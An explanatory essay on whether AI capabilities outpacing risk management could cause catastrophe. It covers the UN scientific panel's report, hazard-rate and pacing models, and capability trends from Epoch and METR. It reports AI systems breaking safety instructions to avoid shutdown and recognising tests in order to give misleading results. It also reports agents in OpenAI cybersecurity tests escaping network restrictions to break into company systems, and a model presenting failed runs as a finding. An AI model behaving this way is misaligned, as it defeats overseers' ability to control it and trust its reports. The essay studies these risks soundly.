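# The gap between AI capabilities and risk management as a source of catastrophic risk

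## The argument and the terms it uses

Many AI researchers argue that AI systems are gaining new abilities faster than developers and governments are learning to keep those systems safe, and that this gap could lead to disaster on a very large scale. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up to assess the evidence on AI for governments, wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective methods of risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

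The panel has 40 members from 37 countries and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*, reported that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. It is therefore inaccurate to report that "the UN says AI may be catastrophic." In the disclaimer at the front, the members call the text a "broad consensus" and add that none of them has to endorse every point. A reader can infer that most of the 40 were willing to keep the sentence about catastrophe in the text, but not that any particular member believes it.

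Some of the panel's examples for the sentence concern malicious people, since novices might use AI for fraud, disinformation, financial manipulation, cyberattacks or biotechnology. Others concern the AI systems themselves. The panel wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising a test and producing misleading results in it. The panel did not say how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and most people would not call fraud a catastrophe, however widespread. The biology example comes closest, but the panel wrote elsewhere in the report that although AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, the true extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The examples leave out military AI because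 the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian matters.

### The terms

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone runs it with suitable tools and effort, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. In the spring of 2026, for instance, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. The model had that capability before anyone used it to examine the code. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision.

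Risk management is the work of identifying, measuring, reducing and overseeing risks. In medicine, for example, a manufacturer tests a new drug in the laboratory, then on a few volunteers, then on many. An independent regulator reviews the results and decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug, and to whom. After approval, doctors report side effects, and the regulator can add a warning or take the drug off the market.

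Many AI safety terms have rough counterparts in drug regulation. An evaluation, like a drug trial, tests what a system can do or tends to do, usually before release. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a prescription rule for a drug or a filter that refuses requests to an AI system for help with a weapon. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend, and it has no counterpart because drugs don't have goals.

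Frontier AI also lacks the standard, independent testing that drugs and aircraft go through, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Developers largely design their own safety tests and choose most of the data that governments see. Older industries had time to learn from their accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the safety plans that developers publish, gives reasons to doubt that AI developers will have that time. Some of the possible harms are global or irreversible, which leaves no second attempt. Dangerous capabilities may arrive before the safeguards for them, an AI system might hide what it can do, and competition rewards developers for moving quickly.

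A catastrophic outcome is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or a lasting loss of human control. It could come about through misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with the help of AI, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop or correct them. A temporary loss of control does not by itself meet this definition. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes one such case. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People then stopped the activity, and nothing close to a catastrophe followed.

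Authors differ on what counts as catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers only three outcomes: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A pandemic that killed a million people would not meet this standard, so evidence that AI could help cause one is weak evidence that AI could end humanity.

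Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap cannot be calculated. It is cleaner to define the gap as the shortfall between the risk management that a system's capabilities call for and the risk management in place, because this compares two things of the same kind. On either definition, the gap can widen without yet being dangerous if safeguards have margin to spare, and a gap that has stayed the same for years may have been unsafe all along.

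### Four premises

The panel stated a conclusion and scattered the reasons for it over some forty pages. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. AI capabilities, and the harm they could do, are growing fast.
2. The means of measuring and containing that harm are growing more slowly.
3. There are routes that lead from the shortfall to a catastrophe.
4. The shortfall will not close in time unless something changes.

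Therefore a catastrophe is a serious possibility, and either risk management must speed up or capabilities must slow down.

The opening premise claims both that AI capabilities are improving and that this improvement increases the potential for harm. Rising test scores support the first claim, but the second needs its own evidence because the effect on harm depends on which capabilities improve. A model that improved only at school mathematics, for example, would give nobody a new way to hurt people. If a model gets better at finding software flaws, it helps both attackers and defenders, and the net effect depends on who can use it first.

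The comparison of speeds is hard to establish. The panel headed one section with the claim that capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". It could plot benchmark scores over several years to track capabilities, but it had nothing similar to plot for risk management. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence of how well any of them work in practice. That is a good reason to think risk management is immature, but much weaker evidence of how fast it is improving, which is what the premise is about. The claim is therefore best read as informed expert judgement.

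Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each step on a route to catastrophe. Something harmful has to start, spread widely, outlast every attempt to stop it, and then prevent recovery. Proof that an AI agent broke its instructions is relevant only to the first step.

The last premise is a forecast about what people will do, and the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives it less support than the accompanying press release does. In the press release, the panel warned that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with the growth of capabilities. If that were literally true, the premise would follow almost immediately. In the report, which is more careful, the panel wrote only that development is already outrunning risk mitigation. It added that rapid international action on shared standards could reduce the risk. It also called the evidence dilemma, in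 which clear proof of a risk may come too late for policymakers to act on, "serious but not insurmountable".

Accepting all four premises is not enough to support the word "must" in the conclusion. That also requires a judgement that the danger is serious enough to justify the measures needed to reduce it, and a choice between remedies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capabilities so that risk management has time to advance. The panel does not make that judgement or choose a remedy, because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Some critics think action is justified without the premises. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that companies' liability for the harm they cause is already sufficient reason to act, and that basing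 the case on a contested account of catastrophe shifts attention from the companies to their models. If they are right, a government could reject the catastrophe argument and still have reason to demand better risk management.

### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the argument is that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and the strong form is that a catastrophe is likely. Much of the public dispute comes from people responding to one form when someone has argued for the other.

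Bengio gave the weak form when the report came out, saying that "science currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not do catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users. Supporting this claim takes only a credible route to catastrophe that no barrier is known to block. That makes it easy to support, perhaps too easy, since science also cannot guarantee that the next strain of influenza will be mild. The claim's substance lies in the particular mechanisms behind it, such as agents that have broken instructions and models that can recognise a test, so it is only as convincing as the evidence for them. To refute it, someone would have to show that every route is closed, and nobody is close to doing that.

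A figure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the economics of pacing, illustrates the strong form. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a period of AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Nobody measured that number. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe needs four things to happen: an AI system acquires harmful goals, its safeguards miss them, people fail to intervene, and the damage proves impossible to contain. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. To reach 75 percent by this route alone, each step would need a chance of about 93 percent. Several independent routes could add up to a high total, but each would need its own estimate.

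It is unclear where such estimates would come from. A drug regulator can count deaths in a trial, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that nobody can test directly for an event like loss of control, and that it is very hard even to say which observable features of an AI system would indicate that one is coming. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger. The strong form of the argument therefore has to rest on indirect evidence: how often AI systems misbehave as they grow more capable, how often safeguards fail under attack, how close near misses came to disaster, and what experts believe.

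The UN panel has kept to the weak form of the argument. In its brief on the OpenAI incident, quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the panel wrote that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood, and that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. The accompanying release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the brief is neither a prediction of a severe loss of control nor evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

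A "serious possibility" lies somewhere between the strong and weak forms of the argument, and the argument arguably gets most of its practical force from claims in that range. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected toll of 10,000. Someone who accepted that chance but thought the strong form wildly exaggerated would still have grounds for precautions on the scale that societies take with medicines and aircraft. But they would need a reason to believe the chance is 1 percent rather than one in a million, and the weak form does not provide one.

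### Where the idea came from

The complaint that legislatures, courts and regulators change more slowly than technology is older than modern AI. Scholars of law and technology call this the pacing problem, a phrase that Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert put in the title of a 2011 book. In the usual version, some people are harmed before the law changes, and society then repairs the damage. AI researchers added the possibility that the damage could be irreparable.

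That version reached the public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said that nobody was planning for or managing the technology with the care it required, which is the gap argument, and proposed the pause as a remedy. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of leading AI companies signed this statement, which names the danger but does not mention a gap.

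Bengio and two dozen co-authors brought the argument to the journal *Science* in 2024, listing loss of control among the extreme risks of advanced AI and warning that safety research was lagging. Governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England had also commissioned a standing review of the evidence. Its interim version was the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, called for faster investment in safety research to keep up with commercial growth in capabilities. More than 100 experts contributed to the next edition of the international review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

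These statements are not independent, and counting them as separate confirmations would partly count the same people and evidence twice. Bengio led the *Science* article, chairs the international reports and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the 2026 international report as its source for the evidence dilemma and for the weakness of current governance. The panel's main contribution was political. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published three weeks before the panel's report, Tony Oweke argued that such a body needs legitimacy with governments as well as scientific credibility. The General Assembly appointed this panel, and its members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

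## When a lag in safety becomes a danger: a model of the gap

Capabilities can grow faster than the means of keeping them safe without causing a catastrophe. Suppose the trucks on a road get 5 percent heavier every year while engineers strengthen a bridge by only 1 percent a year. If the bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the heaviest truck weighs 10, it will take about 35 years for the heaviest truck to exceed the bridge's limit. But if the heaviest truck already weighs 45 tonnes, the bridge is unsafe today, and it would stay unsafe even if truck weight and bridge strength grew at the same rate from now on.

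The word "gap" can therefore mean three things. A gap in time is the delay between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of adequate safeguards for it. A gap in level is the shortfall in protection at a given moment, like the 5 tonnes by which the truck exceeds the bridge's limit. A gap in growth rate is a difference in speed, like 5 percent a year against 1 percent. Only the gap in level is dangerous in itself, and the other two matter because they affect its size.

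Safeguards can fall further short even when the delay in producing them stays the same. Suppose they always arrive a year late. If the danger from an unprotected system doubles every six months, developers are protecting today's systems with safeguards suited to systems a quarter as dangerous. If the danger starts to double every three months, the same delay eventually leaves them with safeguards suited to systems one sixteenth as dangerous.

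A gap in level that never grows is also unsafe. Each overweight truck that crosses the bridge could collapse it, so the total risk grows as long as the trucks keep coming.

### How a monthly risk adds up

The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

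P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. The answer is a little below 12 percent because the later months only count if the earlier ones went well. When H is small, P is almost equal to it. As H grows, P climbs towards 100 percent without reaching it: an H of 0.69 means a 50 percent chance, and an H of 1.39 means 75 percent.

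The chance that a catastrophe has occurred grows over time even if the monthly hazard never rises. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a month, it is 1.2 percent after one year, 11 percent after ten years and 70 percent after a century.

The hazard can also change over time. In this invented example, it starts at 0.1 percent a month, and growing capabilities alone would double it every six months. Safety work counteracts this growth.

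| Safety work halves the hazard every | Monthly hazard after three years | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| (no safety work) | 6.4% | 42% |
| 12 months | 0.8% | 11% |
| 6 months | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 4 months | 0.01% | 1.5% |

When safety work halves the hazard every 12 months, it is slower than capabilities, so the hazard still doubles every year. More than half of the 11 percent risk comes from the third year. When safety work matches the speed of capabilities, the hazard stays at its starting level and the risk is 3.5 percent, which is much lower but keeps growing with time. The hazard shrinks only in the last row, where the total risk would stay below 2 percent however long the process went on.

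The starting hazard matters as much as the speeds at which capabilities and safety improve. If it were one in a million a month, the 11 percent risk over three years would fall to roughly 0.01 percent, and the monthly hazard would take ten years to reach the 0.1 percent at which the example began. Two people can therefore agree on both speeds and still differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of the danger over that period.

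### Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, combines these elements in a model of a single AI developer. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan took both milestones and the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States.

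The developer's main resource is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. Its compute doubles every six months, and it can use it to serve customers, do research that makes its models more capable, or do research that makes them safer. At full speed, customers get 45 percent of the compute, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Better models are also better at AI research, so by the end of the period capability research runs ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

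Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard from every later model, and Gan measures the stock by the size of that reduction. At the usual 5 percent share of compute, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so halving the hazard takes about eight months. Putting all the compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish and some learning needs no dedicated compute. Halving the hazard then takes 2.9 months.

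The danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation. It builds up month by month, since each month gives the model more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance, however long the advance takes. Gan compares them to the dangers of mountaineering, where each day spent high up is risky and so is each stretch climbed. The hazard rate is

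λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × exp(−S)

where F is the level of capability, v is how fast it is rising, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

The formula implies that slowing AI development makes a catastrophe more likely if the extra time produces no safety knowledge. A developer that takes twice as long over every stage of the same increase in capabilities is exposed to state hazard for twice as many months, and faces the same step hazard as before.

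The regulator in the model makes two promises. The risk ceiling is a cap on the hazard rate, set at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The development deadline says that no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. At full speed, the developer breaks the ceiling after about 13 months. By the end of the period the hazard is 1.20 a month. (A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of a catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.)

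Whether both promises can hold comes down to a short calculation:

1. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. At 2.9 months for each halving, with all compute in safety research, this takes at least 17.2 months (the unrounded figures give the extra decimal).
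4. The time available is 30 months: 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.
5. If safety research were less productive than the model assumes, the 17.2 months would stretch. They would fill all 30 months at 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, of the assumed productivity.

At half the assumed productivity, the work would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it is calculated with all the compute going to safety for the entire 30 months, leaving none to build the final model.

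Gan therefore works out a policy that a developer could carry out, called learn-then-replay. For 12 months the developer puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance its models. During that year its compute quadruples. It can then follow its original development schedule a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research. Under this policy the developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a better policy would work.

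At 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Full speed leaves a 75 percent risk even if safety research has its full assumed productivity, in which case learn-then-replay would leave only 2 percent. The policy loses 13 percent of the value that customers would have received over five years, almost all of it at the beginning, when customers get nothing for 30 months. If the regulator could be sure of the full assumed productivity, a shorter learning phase of 7.5 months would also keep the risk to 8 percent, and it would lose only 4.1 percent of the value.

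The ceiling is a weak limit on its own. A developer whose hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy does much better only because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. The AI Futures Project's example of a limit, an average of 1 percent per company per month, is also very loose by the standards of other industries. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

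### What the model takes as given

The AI Futures Project gave the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example", and its members said they were "highly uncertain" about how hard alignment is and how fast capabilities will grow. They also guessed that regulation based on outside risk assessments could reduce the risk to around 40 percent.

The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same two guesses. Gan treated the regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research must be for that pause to lower 75 percent to 40 percent. The result, which Gan calls the fitted productivity, was 8.3 percent of hazard removed per month. The 0.57 and the 0.69 are fractions of it. Gan describes the magnitudes as judgments, not estimates, but a reader who sees "17.2 months" without knowing where it came from could easily mistake it for a finding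 about how long alignment research needs.

Gan also tested full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the 0.57 and 0.69 did not change. But each test lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so the final hazard was still 57 times the ceiling. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the regulator kept the original ceiling, the same calculation would give only about two halvings and just over six months of work. The difficulty of the task therefore depends heavily on how dangerous AI was to begin with and how much danger the regulator will accept.

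A deeper problem is that no one has measured how productive safety research is. Researchers can count papers, or show that a new method catches more misbehaviour in a test. But to use Gan's formula, they would have to say by what percentage the method lowers the chance of losing control of a future model. Dario Amodei has argued that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator could rely on.

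A wrong guess about this productivity can do real harm. When the ceiling binds in Gan's simulations, the developer slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the spare compute into safety research. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the delay is 52 months instead of 12. The monthly hazard is lower, but it lasts so much longer that the total risk rises from 75 percent to 95 percent. In that case, a rule that guarantees a fixed share of compute for safety research does better, cutting the risk by about 15 percentage points.

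The model also stops counting hazard when the period ends, on the grounds that a very capable AI still under control could help align its successors. Someone who doubts that would have to add the hazard of every later year.

### If safety knowledge does not carry over

Learning first makes sense only if the lessons still apply later, and they might not. For example, a method for monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning would be of little use if the next model reasoned in a form people could not read.

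In the invented example, safety work that halves the hazard every six months exactly cancels the growth of capabilities, and the three-year risk is 3.5 percent. But if a new generation of models arrives at the end of each year and makes all earlier safety knowledge useless, researchers who work as fast as before still have to start again from nothing each time. The monthly hazard is then 0.1 percent in the first year, 0.4 percent in the second and 1.6 percent in the third, and the three-year risk is 22 percent. If each new generation wipes out only half of the accumulated halvings, the risk is 10 percent, nearly as high as when safety work is half as fast from the start.

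Gan ran a similar test in which half of the safety knowledge fades over the period. Learn-then-replay then needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, up from 0.69, so it would break the ceiling even if safety research were exactly as productive as the AI Futures Project's guesses imply. A 12-month safety pause at the start still lowers the risk of catastrophe by 44 points, compared with 60 points with full carry-over.

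Fading knowledge also affects when to pause. If none of the knowledge fades, the best time to pause in Gan's model is at the beginning. If half of it fades and stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, the best time is a little after month nine. Pausing then reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The difference is small, and the developer may already have exceeded the ceiling by then.

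In the worst case, safety research achieves nothing. Limiting the share of compute for capability research then adds 5 points to the risk, because the developer spends longer at every level of capability without learning anything. A year-long pause at the start still lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because the developer's compute keeps growing during the pause and lets it move faster through the most dangerous levels later. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that moving faster adds no step hazard of its own, and disappears if the pause comes too late.

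### Would going faster be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the same hazard formula to argue against slowing down. They consider technology as a whole over an unlimited future. If the hazard never falls towards zero, H grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the dangerous period is temporary. In that case, they argue, humanity should pass through it quickly, because stopping at today's level of technology would mean living with today's hazard for ever.

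Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an economic reason to expect the danger to end. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls. In a simulation with a present-day hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, the chance of long-run survival is around 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

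The result does not transfer easily to the gap between AI capabilities and risk management, because it concerns everything accelerating at once, including vaccines and safety tools. A counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner fits the gap argument much better. In it, the hazard is A × x, where A is the danger from technology and x is a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^−2 regardless of how technology changes. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent, but if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

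This example also shows that safety can improve faster than danger grows and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. With A growing as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls every year, but too slowly for its total over time to stay finite. Knowing whether capabilities or safety is growing faster is therefore not enough to prove that a catastrophe is coming or that one can be avoided.

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from different assumptions about the mix of state hazard and step hazard. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's model in effect contains only step hazard. Each advance carries its own risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, so the total risk depends on the number of advances and not on how quickly they follow one another. If there were only state hazard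 and no learning, faster progress would be safer. Gan assumes an even split between the two hazards at full speed, again without any measurement to support it.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that delaying superhuman AI gives people more time to work on alignment, but also more time in which engineered pathogens or other new technologies could destroy them before AI can help. On this view, delay lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with other risks.

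### Spending and speed limits under uncertainty

Another group of models estimates how much to spend on safety. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. On this basis, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades. In most scenarios in the full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

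Jones writes that the 5 percent figure depends "on the effectiveness of such investment", which is Gan's unknown productivity in another form. In his *Discussion* of Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called it "admirably bold" and noted the "huge uncertainty" about its parameters, but agreed that a lack of data is no reason to abandon the question.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) likewise find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety. If the risk cannot be eliminated, a planner who cares about human welfare may prefer not to develop the most powerful AI. That result depends on how people value extreme wealth. If there is no upper limit to how much better life can get, the expected gains from AI can outweigh the risk of extinction, although the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce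 that risk.

In practice, competing companies decide how fast to develop AI, and a planner who weighs everyone's welfare is a modelling simplification. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the competition directly. They find that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology, because these shape how developers divide their resources between speed and safety. In Gan's model, by contrast, the developer follows a given rule, and the only trace of a rival is a deadline.

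*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a company that cares less than the public about the harm it may do, or knows more about its technology than the regulator does. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

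The guarantee holds whatever the company knows or wants, but it does not cover mistakes in the regulator's own beliefs about the danger, which determine where the cap is set. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to cases where safety research can make a harmful technology harmless, so that waiting provides protection as well as information. To set the cap in those cases, the regulator would also need to know how quickly the research works.

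## How fast AI capabilities are improving

Researchers can measure progress in capabilities more easily than progress in safety, because they can give successive AI models the same benchmark and compare the scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. It stops being useful for tracking progress once the best models get nearly everything right, because their scores then stop rising even if the models keep improving.

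The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so it can compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, overtaking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated that the top score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend.

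A point on this scale has no natural meaning, so a model that scores 174 is not 7 percent better than one that scores 162, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10. The index is more useful for checking whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this using four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several curves to part of the data, including a straight line and a curve that bends upwards, and checked which one best predicted the rest. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

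### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR finds out how long a range of tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

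p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the model's chance of success is one half.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of tasks that take a person 12 hours, which is a low standard for most work. If its odds of success were inversely proportional to task length (b = 1), it would succeed on 80 percent of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes.

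The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. The last two rows alone imply a doubling every three months, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

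The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a doubling time of four to seven months, which is equivalent to growth of about 3.3 to 8 times a year, or 11 to 64 times over two years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about 10 times a year, after METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. The post also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the compute they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable share of their total compute.

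If the panel's range has held since February, the best models now have time horizons of roughly 32 to 68 hours, or between four and nine working days. This estimate is an extrapolation and applies to software tasks like METR's. It can't be used directly in the hazard models, because nobody has shown that danger doubles when the time horizon does. The six-month doubling of danger in the example above was invented.

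### Test scores and useful work

A common objection is that benchmarks overstate AI capabilities. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train their models for the test, and ordinary work is messier. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) examined this objection by giving six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results as they would grade a colleague's.

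The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. These mistakes wasted the experiment and would have misled anyone who read only the summary.

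In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, in another round, again none of six models met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much of a job it can take over.

The objection weakens claims about how capable AI is much more than claims about how fast it is improving. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, the best score on Epoch's own work rose by 17 points between reports published three weeks apart. An earlier attempt by Epoch's Anson Ho to automate his own job had failed on every task. Epoch has also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually do it on the first try. Removing tasks as soon as models master them will make the test understate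 progress.

AI models' abilities are also uneven. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher in mathematics than in software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the index's usual pace. In software engineering, it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. An average score can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability in a particular area. This matters for risk management because a model that is unreliable at most office work can still be very good at the one thing that makes it dangerous.

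### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these trends come from models that outsiders can test. Developers also have stronger, unreleased models, which they use to build the next ones. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR's researchers examine how much its AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, but METR took no payment.

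METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

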